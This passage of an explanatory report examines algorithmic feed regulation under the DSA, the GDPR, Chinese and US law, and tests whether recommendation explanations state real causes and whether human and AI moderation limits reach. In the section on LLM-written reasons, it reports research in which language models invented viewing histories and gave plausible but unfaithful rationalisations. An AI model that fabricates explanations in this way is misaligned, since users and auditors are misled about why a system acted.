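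Article 27 also does not require platforms to disclose numbers. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* explains that platforms don't have to disclose every parameter, and that the duty does not cover search engines. The statement "replies count more than likes" would have been true of both sets of weights that X published, even though a reply's value relative to a like fell by more than half between them.

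The Act treats other questions about the feed differently:

| Who asks | What the platform owes | Where the answer appears |
|---|---|---|
| A viewer, about an ordinary post (Article 27) | The main criteria for the feed as a whole, and reasons for their relative importance | Terms and conditions |
| A viewer, about an advertisement (Article 26) | The advertiser, who paid, and the main criteria for choosing this viewer | Directly from the advertisement |
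| An author, about a demoted post (Article 17) | The facts, the rule, any use of automation, and how to appeal | A notice, by the time the demotion starts |
| A regulator, about a very large platform (Article 40) | The design, logic, functioning and testing of the recommender | A reply to the request |

Someone whose post is demoted gets much more legal protection than someone who is shown a promoted post. The platform must let the person who wrote the demoted post complain, and it cannot rely on software alone to decide the complaint.

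The duty to give reasons applies only when a platform restricts a post because it considers the post illegal or against its terms. If a post ranks low because the model predicts few replies, the platform doesn't have to tell the author why. It is less clear whether the duty covers borderline content. By definition, such content doesn't break the rules, so a platform might argue that it owes the author no reasons for demoting it. A regulator could reply that if the terms provide for such demotions, the post must in some sense conflict with them.

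### When a recommendation counts as a decision

European data protection law may require a fuller explanation in some cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. A company that makes such decisions must give people meaningful information about the logic involved, and usually a way to challenge the result before a human.

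The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, considered whether this covers recommendations. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, it wrote that it could not rule this out, "notably when they can have serious consequences for individuals".

Not every item in a feed counts as a decision under the guidelines. The draft version, EDPB (2025), gave housing and job recommenders as examples of systems that might qualify. It also cited older guidance under which a decision must have the potential to significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent effect, or, at the extreme, lead to exclusion or discrimination. A nurse who never sees a hospital's vacancies can't apply for them, whereas a user who sees the parking complaint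 first loses only a few seconds.

The law is hard to apply to feeds whose effects build up. Seeing hundreds of videos about dieting may affect a teenager's health even if no single video would. The legal term "decision" fits one loan refusal much better than a thousand small choices by a ranking model, and the Board's wording doesn't settle whether those choices should be counted together.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for automatically suspending drivers over low ratings or suspected fraud, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed. This is an easier case than content recommendation because a suspended driver loses income at once, and it is clear which decision caused the loss.

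Objecting to the draft, Meta argued that Article 22 was meant for decisions about matters such as credit, health care, employment and education, and that the Board was misapplying it to ordinary recommendations. It also argued that people could review only a small fraction of the billions of content moderation decisions that large platforms make each year. Meta has a good case about ordinary posts, and the Board's examples suggest that the Board mostly agrees. The argument about volume is weaker for recommendations, since a platform could limit human review to the few kinds of recommendation that affect jobs or housing.

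The EDPB (2026) counted 33 responses to the consultation, 18 of them from companies and business associations. Some respondents wanted the Board to acknowledge the benefits of profiling, while civil society groups wanted more caution about large-scale personalisation. In the final version, the Board added that not all recommenders pose risks, but kept the possibility that a recommendation could count as a decision.

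If one does qualify, the explanation need not include the whole model. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring that the draft cites, the EU's Court of Justice held that sending someone a complex formula was not enough. It suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual, a statement of what the system would have done if one stated thing had been different. An operator could produce one by changing a user's history and running the recommender again. But *FunnelAudit* showed that changing one thing at a time can miss a real cause when other parts of the system compensate for the change, so a court would need to ask how the operator had tested its answer.

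The guidelines also cover Article 38 of the DSA, which requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. The Board wants platforms to present both options equally, without nudging people towards profiling. While someone uses the version without profiling, the platform should not keep profiling them for later use.

Meta replied that neither law contains these requirements. It added that people who switch between feeds would find the personalised one worse each time they came back. Article 38 mentions neither equal presentation nor a pause in profiling. The Board derives both largely from the GDPR's general principles, including the rule that companies should collect no more data than they need. Its guidelines don't bind courts, so a judge may eventually have to decide. Either way, Article 38 lets people leave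 the personalised feed but doesn't require platforms to explain how it works.

### China's rules

China's *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation for Internet Information Services* took effect in March 2022, before the EU adopted the DSA. Four government bodies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator.

The Chinese rules share several features with the European ones. Article 16 requires companies to tell users clearly that they use algorithmic recommendation, and to publish its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Under Article 17, users must have either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or an easy way to turn recommendations off. They must also be able to select or delete the tags that describe them. Companies must give an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on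 users' rights and interests, a threshold that resembles the GDPR's.

Article 24, which has no direct counterpart in the DSA, requires a company whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people to file information about its algorithm within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm, where the company uses it and the company's own security assessment. The regulator published a first list of 30 algorithms in August 2022, including the one behind Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok. The public entries are short descriptions, so the state learns much more from the filings than users do.

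Article 11 of China's rules requires companies to set up ways for staff to intervene in recommendations, and to actively show content that fits "mainstream" values in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending topics. The state has a say in what staff should promote, so human intervention has a different purpose there than at YouTube, where raters apply guidelines that the company wrote.

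The Chinese case is the clearest example of what critics of regulation fear, because a government that knows in detail how a recommender works can more easily demand changes to it. Not every disclosure law is a form of censorship, and Chinese users did gain an opt-out. But the risk is a good reason to separate the power to inspect a feed from the power to decide what it promotes, and to publish as much as possible so that the public can also check the inspectors' work.

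The maximum fine for breaking many of the rules, including those on filing and opting out, is only 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), though the authorities can also order a company to suspend updates to its service.

### Lawsuits and state laws in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the DSA. Pressure on recommenders comes mainly from lawsuits and from state laws about children.

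Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Many families, school districts and states have therefore sued over the design of the apps, including endless scrolling and recommendations. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first such case to reach a verdict there. Such a verdict compensates the plaintiff but doesn't require the company to explain its ranking. However, these lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, and the public may learn more from those than from the companies' voluntary disclosures.

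Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case continue because it considered the recommendations TikTok's own speech rather than its users'. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit rejected a similar argument about Facebook's algorithm in *M.P. v. Meta*.

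The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that a platform expresses itself when it arranges a feed according to its own content standards. The First Amendment gives such a feed some protection. Under the two decisions, if a feed is a company's own speech, the company has a stronger defence against regulation but may have a weaker one against people the feed harms.

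The Supreme Court left open how the Constitution treats an algorithm that responds only to users' behaviour, so the answer for any feed depends partly on how it works. Demoting borderline content expresses a company's judgment, while predicting that someone will keep watching arguably does not. Most feeds do both, and a judge who can't see the weights will struggle to tell which matters more.

In 2024, California passed a law barring "addictive feeds", which select posts using information about the user, for children whose parents haven't consented. New York passed a similar law that year. Neither law requires platforms to explain their recommendations. For children, both laws set as the default something like the feed without profiling that is an option in Europe. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged California's law on free-speech grounds, but in September 2025 the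 Ninth Circuit declined to block its main restrictions on feeds. The court reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works.

Engadget reports that Google, Meta and TikTok sued California in November 2026 over a law that bars companies from giving users under 16 access to potentially "addictive features".

Laws that require only disclosure can also fail. Another California law made large platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. A duty to publish numerical weights might be easier to defend because it would require facts rather than opinions on controversial subjects. An American version of the DSA's risk assessments, which require companies to judge their effects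 on elections and civic discourse, would be much harder to defend.

### TikTok's American algorithm

Congress took a different approach to TikTok, regulating who controls the feed without requiring anyone to explain it to users. A 2024 law required ByteDance to give up control of the app's American business or face a ban. It also prohibited the two sides from cooperating to run a recommendation algorithm after the separation.

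On 22 January 2026 TikTok announced a joint venture to run its American service. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. According to the announcement, the venture will retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on American users' data, and Oracle will host the algorithm in its American cloud and help review the source code. The venture decides on content moderation in the United States, while TikTok's global business still runs advertising, online shopping and marketing there.

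Chinese officials had said in September 2025 that the deal would involve a licence for the algorithm, which suggests that ByteDance still owns the underlying technology. The announcement did not cover the terms of such a licence or whether the venture would receive later improvements from ByteDance. Receiving them may be hard to reconcile with the ban on cooperation, but without them the American feed may gradually diverge from the one used elsewhere.

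Retraining also does not change the ranking weights, which people set separately. If the venture kept ByteDance's weights, the American feed could still be optimized for much the same goals. The announcement included neither the weights nor a promise to publish the test results. Oracle can inspect the code, but as a part-owner, it would not meet the DSA's independence standard for auditors.

Within days of the handover, some users accused TikTok of suppressing videos critical of President Trump, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an investigation. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre. Users could not tell from their own screens which explanation was right, because a technical failure and a deliberate demotion can both leave a new video with almost no views.

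## Do the explanations shown to users state the real causes?

Some apps give a reason for showing a particular post, although Article 27 doesn't require one. On TikTok, a user can open the share menu and tap "Why this video?" TikTok said the tool was meant to help people understand why they got that video, in an announcement quoted in Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them*. A reporter for dot.LA tried the tool and read that "you shared similar videos" and that the video was popular in the country. The reporter often sent recipes to friends, so "similar" might have meant other recipes, but it could also have meant videos with the same Christmas song or videos with thousands of likes.

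An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused a recommendation, but it can persuade users without doing so. Social Media Today pointed out that TikTok tells users the reasons "may include" the ones listed, which makes the explanation hard to prove wrong.

### The account that never commented

Researchers have nevertheless found some of these notices to be wrong. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts to collect TikTok videos and the explanations attached to them. Because the researchers controlled everything the accounts did, they could check each explanation against the account's actual activity and the video's own data. TikTok attached "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it recommended to an account that had never posted a comment.

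If TikTok's explanation for a recommendation cites a comment the user never made, the explanation is false, and showing this doesn't require access to TikTok's model. The cause of the error is much less clear. TikTok's software might use one message for several kinds of engagement, or it might draw on what similar users did. Either would be careless rather than deliberately misleading, but the user would still get a false reason.

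The check behind the 34% figure catches reasons that misstate the user's behaviour, but not true statements about something that made no difference, so the figure is not an error rate for TikTok's explanations as a whole. If an account had commented on one football video, the same message on another football video would pass, even if the comment had not affected the ranking. Mousavi and colleagues also found that the explanations always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". Popularity may well be a real cause, but it doesn't explain why TikTok chose that video over other popular ones.

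The audit is also getting old, and TikTok may have fixed the messages since. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such studies are hard to reproduce and that their results often hold only for a short time. When its researchers checked their own automated accounts, the likes and follows were missing from most of them, and ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same problem. Such gaps could lead an auditor to accuse TikTok of ignoring actions it had never recorded, but they can't explain why TikTok told an account with no comments that it had "commented".

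False reasons can mislead auditors as well as users. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit can become circular if the auditor relies on a platform's own inaccurate explanations to judge whether the platform obeys the DSA.

### Three ways to calculate a reason

The simplest way to explain a recommendation is to name the video in the user's history that is most similar to the recommended one. One common measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of people who watched both videos by the number who watched at least one. If 500 people watched both and 2,000 watched at least one, the similarity is 0.25. This method is quick, but *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that it depends on how alike the items are and not on how the recommender made its decision.

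Attribution methods divide a recommendation's score among the inputs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the inputs, runs the recommender on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time and credits each with the average change it makes to the score over every possible order, as the Shapley–Shubik index does for voters joining a coalition.

A counterfactual method looks for the smallest set of the user's actions whose removal would change the recommendation. In an invented example, a user has watched five videos, and the two best candidates are a video about restoring an iron pan and one about a bicycle tour. The recommender scores each candidate by adding up the points it receives for each watched video.

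| Video in the history | Points for the pan | Points for the tour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baking bread | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Making pasta | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Sharpening knives | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| Repairing a bicycle | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Training for a marathon | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | +2 |

The pan video beats the bicycle tour by 11 points to 9. Attribution would pick out the knife video, which gave the pan video 4 of its 11 points. But the knife video also gave the bicycle tour 3 points, so without it the pan video would still have won by 7 to 6.

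Without the bread video, the tour would have won by 9 to 8, so "because you watched a video about baking bread" is a correct counterfactual explanation. "Because you watched a video about making pasta" is also correct, since removing that video instead gives the same result. Each names a single action, so neither is simpler, and the app could truthfully show either one. Attribution isn't wrong here either. It measures how much each video contributed, while the counterfactual identifies a change that would have altered the outcome.

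### From five videos to a real history

*PRINCE* (Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues, 2019) does much the same calculation for a recommender that works on a network of users, products, reviews and categories. An imaginary walker starts at the user and follows links at random, with a 15% chance at each step of jumping back to the start. The system recommends the product where the walker is most likely to be found. Each of the user's purchases, ratings and reviews is a link out of the starting point.

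For each rival product, PRINCE calculates how much each link favours the recommended product over the rival (the last column of the table). It removes links, starting with the largest difference, until the rival ranks higher. It then repeats this for the other rivals and keeps the smallest set of removed links. With this type of recommender, removing one link doesn't change the order of the others, so the method always finds a smallest set without trying every combination. If several sets are equally small, PRINCE returns only one.

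The length of an explanation depends partly on how many products the software considers as replacements for the recommended one. On data from Amazon shoppers, explanations averaged 5.09 actions when the replacement had to come from the top three products and 1.80 when it could come from the top 20. With more candidates, the software is more likely to find one that a small change would put in first place.

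One shopper's top recommendation was a baby stroller. PRINCE traced it to a high rating for a nursery storage unit. Without that rating, the system would have recommended a device for streaming television. But the action that contributed most to the stroller's score was a high rating for men's hair paste, because another customer had liked both products. A company that chose explanations by how sensible they sounded would leave out the hair paste, even though it was a real part of the calculation.

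*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) addresses a similar mismatch, in which viewers of obscure films get explanations full of popular ones. Its method removes films that don't fit the viewer's profile before looking for a counterfactual. The explanations then match the viewer's taste better, but if the recommender relied on the popular films, the filter may have removed the true cause.

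Most of these methods also need access to the recommender. Ghazimatin and colleagues argue that only the company running it can give a true explanation, while outsiders can just find connections that look convincing. Even the company's explanation would be partial if it covered only the user's actions. A notice reading "because you comment on local posts" on the parking complaint that outranked a baby photo would leave out the weight Facebook put on comments and the retrieval routes that Li and colleagues studied.

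Explanations get much longer with a neural network. Cahlik and colleagues trained one on the MovieLens film ratings and used seven methods to find which films they would have to delete from a person's history to push the top recommendation out of the first five. The average was between 10 and 21 films, depending on the method. Even the most concise method found an answer of one or two films in only 7% of the cases it solved. An explanation that names a single film would therefore usually be incomplete for this recommender. The true minimum may be somewhat smaller, because not all of these methods guarantee the shortest list. Pushing a film out of the top five is also a bigger change than moving it out of first place.

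Not every recommender needs such long lists. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) reports a method that reliably gives faithful explanations, particularly when the inputs are yes-or-no facts. Its user study covered merchant recommendations in a banking app, a far simpler setting than a video feed.

### Reasons written by a language model

Few people would read a list of 16 films, so Cahlik and colleagues used language models to summarise the lists. Each model received the genres and release years of up to 20 films from the counterfactual, along with up to 20 others from the same person's history. It then completed the phrase "Because you watched" with a reason such as "comedy and drama films from 1990s".

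The researchers measured what share of the films in the counterfactual fitted each summary. After they trained the models to write better summaries, the average share was between 32% and 52%, depending on the model and the counterfactual method. This was only 8 to 22 percentage points higher than the share for the rest of the person's history. One published example, "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", got full marks for its language but matched 25% of the films in the counterfactual and 45% of the others, so it better described the films that weren't needed to change the result.

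Cahlik and colleagues conclude that the summaries stay grounded in the counterfactuals. That seems too generous, because the sentences fit, on average, about half of the films at best. The poor fit may come partly from the recommender, which could be using patterns that don't correspond to any genre or decade.

These models started from a calculated cause, but many systems ask a language model to justify a recommendation that another model has already made. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) calls the result a "faithfulness gap", since the text may be a plausible rationalisation. Other systems learn to write explanations from customer reviews, which can show why people like a hotel but not why a recommender would suggest it. *FIRE* (2025) finds that these systems often produce vague praise.

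In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to explain their film recommender's recommendations. The recommender finds a path through a network, for example from a user who watched *Interstellar* to the category of drama films and then to *Dark Water*. The researchers sometimes gave the model the path or the user's history and sometimes deliberately withheld both. When the model had no information about the user's tastes, it invented a viewing history or a favourite genre. Two other models did the same.

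The researchers then had 216 people rate five types of explanation from 1 to 5 on qualities such as transparency and whether the explanation helped them understand the recommendation. The type with the highest average, 3.63, was written without knowledge of the history or the path. Its writer was told only to address a lay user and increase transparency. Explanations that used the real path had the lowest average, 3.12.

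People don't necessarily prefer false explanations. The top four types had similar ratings, and the explanations based only on the path were very short, averaging about 28 words. Participants tended to rate longer explanations higher, so they may have been rewarding detail. They were also imagining themselves as someone else, and would probably have noticed an invented film more easily in their own history. Still, a company can't use the ratings to judge whether its explanations are faithful. Fourteen language models that rated the same texts were no more reliable at spotting the inventions.

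Some tests have the same weakness. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders, measures "faithfulness" partly by checking an explanation's claims against facts about the item. An explanation that correctly called a film a comedy would pass this check even if the recommender had chosen the film for some other reason.

*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) describes a system that trains a language model to write explanations that help predict what a person will like. The explanations contained information relevant to the recommender's predictions and agreed with the reasons consumers themselves gave. This is better evidence that explanations state the real causes than a high rating for style, but information can be relevant to a prediction without having determined it.

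*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) separates explanations for users from those that help engineers examine the model. Some newer recommenders are language models that write out their reasoning before choosing an item. Because this text comes before the choice, it could be part of the cause. Researchers could test this by changing one stated reason and checking whether the recommendation changes.

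### What users find in the apps

Real apps rarely give users explanations this elaborate. *Behind the Feed* (Guo and Wei, 2026) catalogued the labels, menus and settings that give users information about ranking, advertising or moderation on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. It recorded 210 examples in the mobile apps, 114 of them about recommendations.

| | Recommendations (114) | Advertisements (67) |
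|---|---|---|
| Visible without opening a menu | 9% | 36% |
| Linked to a history, log or public record | 7% | 25% |
| Offered a way to challenge the decision | 2% | 0% |

Guo and Wei did not judge whether the explanations were true. Their figures suggest that users usually couldn't judge either, because few recommendation notices linked to anything they could check. The apps also change often and can differ between users, so the percentages describe what the researchers found at one time.

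For *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*, Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 515 American adults and asked them for screenshots of such notices. Most notices referred to the user's behaviour, the behaviour of people in their network, or sponsorship. Respondents were critical of the algorithms and wanted more openness, so the notices had evidently not satisfied them.

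In other studies, people compare or rate explanations. Ghazimatin and colleagues showed 500 online workers two kinds, one listing the user's own actions and another tracing a path through other people. Seventy percent found the first more useful, and about three-quarters objected to appearing in other people's explanations or wanted anonymity. But in a separate test, PRINCE's explanations, which are of the first kind, averaged 1.91 out of 3 for usefulness, just below "partially useful", and the path explanations averaged 1.78. In *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025), 326 people rated explanations for qualities that included transparency, trust and persuasion. Those explanations were written from a recommender whose workings are easy to interpret.

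These measures mostly record what people think of an explanation. Someone can feel well informed and still be wrong about how the feed works. A better test of understanding would be to have people predict what the recommender would show if they stopped doing what the explanation mentioned, then compare their predictions with what it actually shows.

### When a simpler reason is good enough

Companies can reasonably reply that users don't need a list of every cause. In the five-video example, an app could tell the user "You watch cooking videos". This leaves out the points, the bicycle tour and the fact that the knife video counted toward both candidates. But it covers both bread and pasta, and may be more useful than naming either one. A user who deleted the bread video might soon see the pan again after watching another baking video, while one who knew cooking was the reason could avoid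 the whole subject.

"You commented on similar videos" can't help in this way if the person has never commented, because they have nothing to stop doing. Even a greatly simplified reason can be useful if changing what it names would change the feed. Users also need to know what a control will do. Only 9% of the notices in Guo and Wei's collection, which also covered advertising and moderation, explained how widely an action would apply or how long it would last.

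A platform could test its notices by randomly giving some users a specific reason, others a generic one and the rest none, with the same controls for everyone. If the specific reasons helped, the people who got them should need fewer attempts to remove unwanted posts, and those posts should take longer to reappear. A rise in trust or satisfaction would not be enough evidence that the reasons helped, because an invented reason might produce that too.

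Outside researchers could run a smaller version with automated accounts. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a way to copy an account in TikTok's mobile app so that several accounts start with the same history. If a notice gave recipe sharing as the reason for a recommendation, one copy could stop sharing recipes while another continued. The researchers would also need pairs of copies that behaved identically, because two feeds can differ by chance. If stopping changed the feed no more than chance did, the notice probably did not identify a cause the user could act on.

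## Does human review reach what the algorithm promotes?

A company that explains its feed poorly to users could still supervise it well. People would have to catch the posts that should not spread, and their decisions would have to reduce how many users see those posts. Supervision can fail because nobody reviews a post, because a person or a classifier misjudges it, or because a correct judgment doesn't reduce its reach. Better-trained reviewers can't help if a post never reaches them or if the ranking formula keeps it at the top of the feed despite their decision.

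### Looking for one post in a thousand

When violations are rarer, a larger share of a classifier's flags are wrong. If 1,000 of a million posts break a rule, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest makes 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones. Only about 8% of its flags are right. Violations can be this rare in practice. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07% to 0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content at about 0.2%.

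The operator must then decide what to do with the 10,890 flagged posts. Reviewing them all by hand would take about 180 hours at a minute each. Demoting them all automatically would wrongly demote 9,990 posts that don't break the rule. The operator could also make the classifier stricter, so it flags only the posts most likely to break the rule, but it would then miss more violations. The two stricter settings in this table are invented.

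| Setting | Violations caught | Innocent posts flagged | Violations missed | Flags that are right | Time to check all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8% | 182 hours |
| Middle | 700 | 999 | 300 | 41% | 28 hours |
| Strict | 500 | 100 | 500 | 83% | 10 hours |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) counts hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. If the number were 200 billion, about 50,000 people would have to work eight hours every day to check every flag from the broad setting. Fewer than 3,000 could check every flag from the strict setting. Meta has about 40,000 people working on safety and security, according to its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), and presumably many of them don't review posts.

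Accuracy is a poor measure when violations are this rare. Precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of violations caught, are much more informative. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms reported under the DSA for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation. Its systems are usually right when they act but miss nearly half of violations, much like the strict setting in the table.

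Instagram reported a recall of 0.73, while TikTok and X reported more than 0.93. YouTube's figure for users' content was 0.0015, which is so low that YouTube may have calculated it differently. The companies produced all these numbers themselves. Recall is also the hardest of the three to measure, because someone has to search the unflagged posts for violations.

### Posts that nobody checks

Human reviewers never see most posts, and software often decides alone even on those it flags. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The company had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026).

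Those figures cover removals. Facebook's DSA report also covers demotions, which are more relevant to what a feed promotes. In the first half of 2025, Facebook demoted 9.0 million posts in the EU as fact-checked misinformation. It counted 78% of these demotions as automated, presumably because software can apply one fact-checker's verdict to many copies of a claim. Facebook demoted another 1.2 million posts for reasons such as nudity, graphic violence and drugs, and software made all but 26 of those decisions.

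Meta's software moves posts up the queue for human review if they could cause serious harm, are spreading quickly or are likely to break a rule. This makes the volume of posts much more manageable because some get far more views than others. If the 1,000 most popular of a million posts received half of all views, one person spending a minute on each could check them all in about 17 hours.

A post has to start spreading before its popularity can move it up the review queue. People review all the notices of illegal content that Facebook receives under the DSA, and the median time to act on one was 9.2 hours. A popular post may have reached most of its audience by then. Ordering the queue by popularity also does little about harm that comes from many obscure posts, such as hundreds of different dieting videos in a teenager's feed.

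Reviewers also have to understand the language of the content they review. TikTok said in 2024 that it moderated content in more than 70 languages, but it had no moderators for Maltese or Irish, according to Euronews (2024). In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined, X gave accuracy figures for only seven of the EU's 24 official languages, and Pinterest gave none. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of posts, so it reported by country instead.

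Even the share of decisions that people make is uncertain. The DSA requires platforms to record each restriction and the reasons for it in a public database. Facebook and Instagram marked none of their decisions there as fully automated, although their summary reports described extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual. Trujillo and colleagues find this implausible because X made almost all of them on the day the content appeared.

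### Wrong decisions

In December 2025 Meta published its first worldwide figures for the precision of its removals, which were just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake. By mid-2026 the averages were around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That figure is low mainly because Meta removes so little, so precision is more useful to someone whose post was removed.

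Meta estimates precision by having reviewers recheck a sample of the posts it acted on. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same post, with a third settling any disagreement. The page defines precision in terms of removed content, so the published averages don't show how often Meta is right to demote a post.

Appeals give some indication. These are Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025:

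| Reason for demotion | Demotions | Appeals | Demotions lifted | Lifted, as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checked misinformation | 8,982,386 | 207,579 | 9,303 | 4% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 496,991 | 86,405 | 48,668 | 56% |
| Violent and graphic content | 284,781 | 47,845 | 28,143 | 59% |
| Drugs | 167,246 | 29,688 | 15,392 | 52% |
| Hateful conduct | 48,115 | 9,516 | 4,358 | 46% |
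| All reasons except misinformation | 1,223,732 | 219,408 | 123,100 | 56% |

Facebook reversed 56% of the demotions that users appealed, excluding those that came from fact-checks. The error rate for all such demotions is probably lower, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. If every demotion that nobody appealed was correct, the rate was about 10%. The true rate is probably between 10% and 56%, though both figures are rough because some appeals concern demotions from an earlier period. Even 10% would be high for decisions that almost no one checks in advance.

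Facebook also mistakenly leaves posts up. People whose reports it had rejected asked for another review 1.9 million times, and Facebook then removed the post in about 10% of cases. Under the DSA, users can also take a dispute to an independent body. These bodies examined more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Like the requests to Facebook, these cases include only decisions that users chose to contest.

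Facebook later reversed 5.9% of its automated decisions on Slovenian content, 10.7% on English, 18.5% on German, 23.1% on Italian and 24.7% on Maltese. Smaller languages did not consistently have higher reversal rates. Irish and Estonian had some of the lowest, while Spanish, with far more speakers and reviewers, had one of the highest. A low rate may mean that the software is accurate, that few people appeal, or that reviewers don't recognise the mistakes. Meta warns that not every reversal corrects an error and that some errors are never reversed.

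Employees had raised concerns about demotions years earlier. The documents that Cameron and colleagues list include a 2021 warning that demotions based on "community review" were less accurate than they should have been, partly because the system relied on web addresses. This may be because a system that judges posts by their links can't distinguish those recommending an article from those mocking it. Another employee warned that restrictions and demotions were disproportionately affecting posts about Palestine.

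Even a low error rate matters when a platform makes so many decisions. Meta told the Oversight Board, the independent body it set up to review its moderation, that it was trying to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day. The Board calculated that 99% accuracy would still leave a million mistakes a day.

### Language models as reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would gradually take over most of the reviewing now done by outside contractors, while people would keep the complex cases (The Tech Portal, *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors*, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that language models have already replaced people for about half of moderation requests. Meta wants that share to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the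 year.

The company says that in its tests these models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and catch 10% more violations. That would be a worthwhile improvement on average, but the models could still do worse in some languages or subjects. The size of the improvement is also hard to judge without knowing how many mistakes people make. Facebook once refused to give the Oversight Board separate error rates for its moderators and automation, according to a decision reproduced by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law.

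There is some evidence that users see less prohibited content. Adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes this to using language models to close gaps in enforcement. But Meta had announced in March, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that the next reports would also use AI to help measure how common violations are. If similar models enforce a rule and label the sample used to measure violations, a violating post that both miss is not counted. Some of the fall could therefore come from the change in measurement.

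Some Meta employees told The Guardian that the automated tools handle nuance poorly, especially outside English, and that layoffs have cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). An insider told the Financial Times that the models still remove or "shadow-ban" harmless posts. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. These totals include only the cases the group recorded and don't show how many were mistakes. Meta denies political bias and says users can appeal.

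A language model's mistakes may also be harder to catch than a person's. If one reviewer misunderstands a slang term, others may still get it right, but a single model is likely to repeat the error wherever the term appears. Meta trains its models on reviewers' past decisions, so the models may also reproduce the reviewers' mistakes. As the company employs fewer reviewers, it will have fewer new human decisions that could reveal these errors.

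### Correct judgments that did not change reach

Facebook sometimes correctly identified a harmful post but failed to limit its reach. In 2019 one of its data scientists discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. Merrill and Oremus report that an average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion. Facebook could demote a post by halving its score, but an employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." Halving would push a post with a score of 400 well down the feed, but a post with a score of a billion would still have 500 million and stay at the top.

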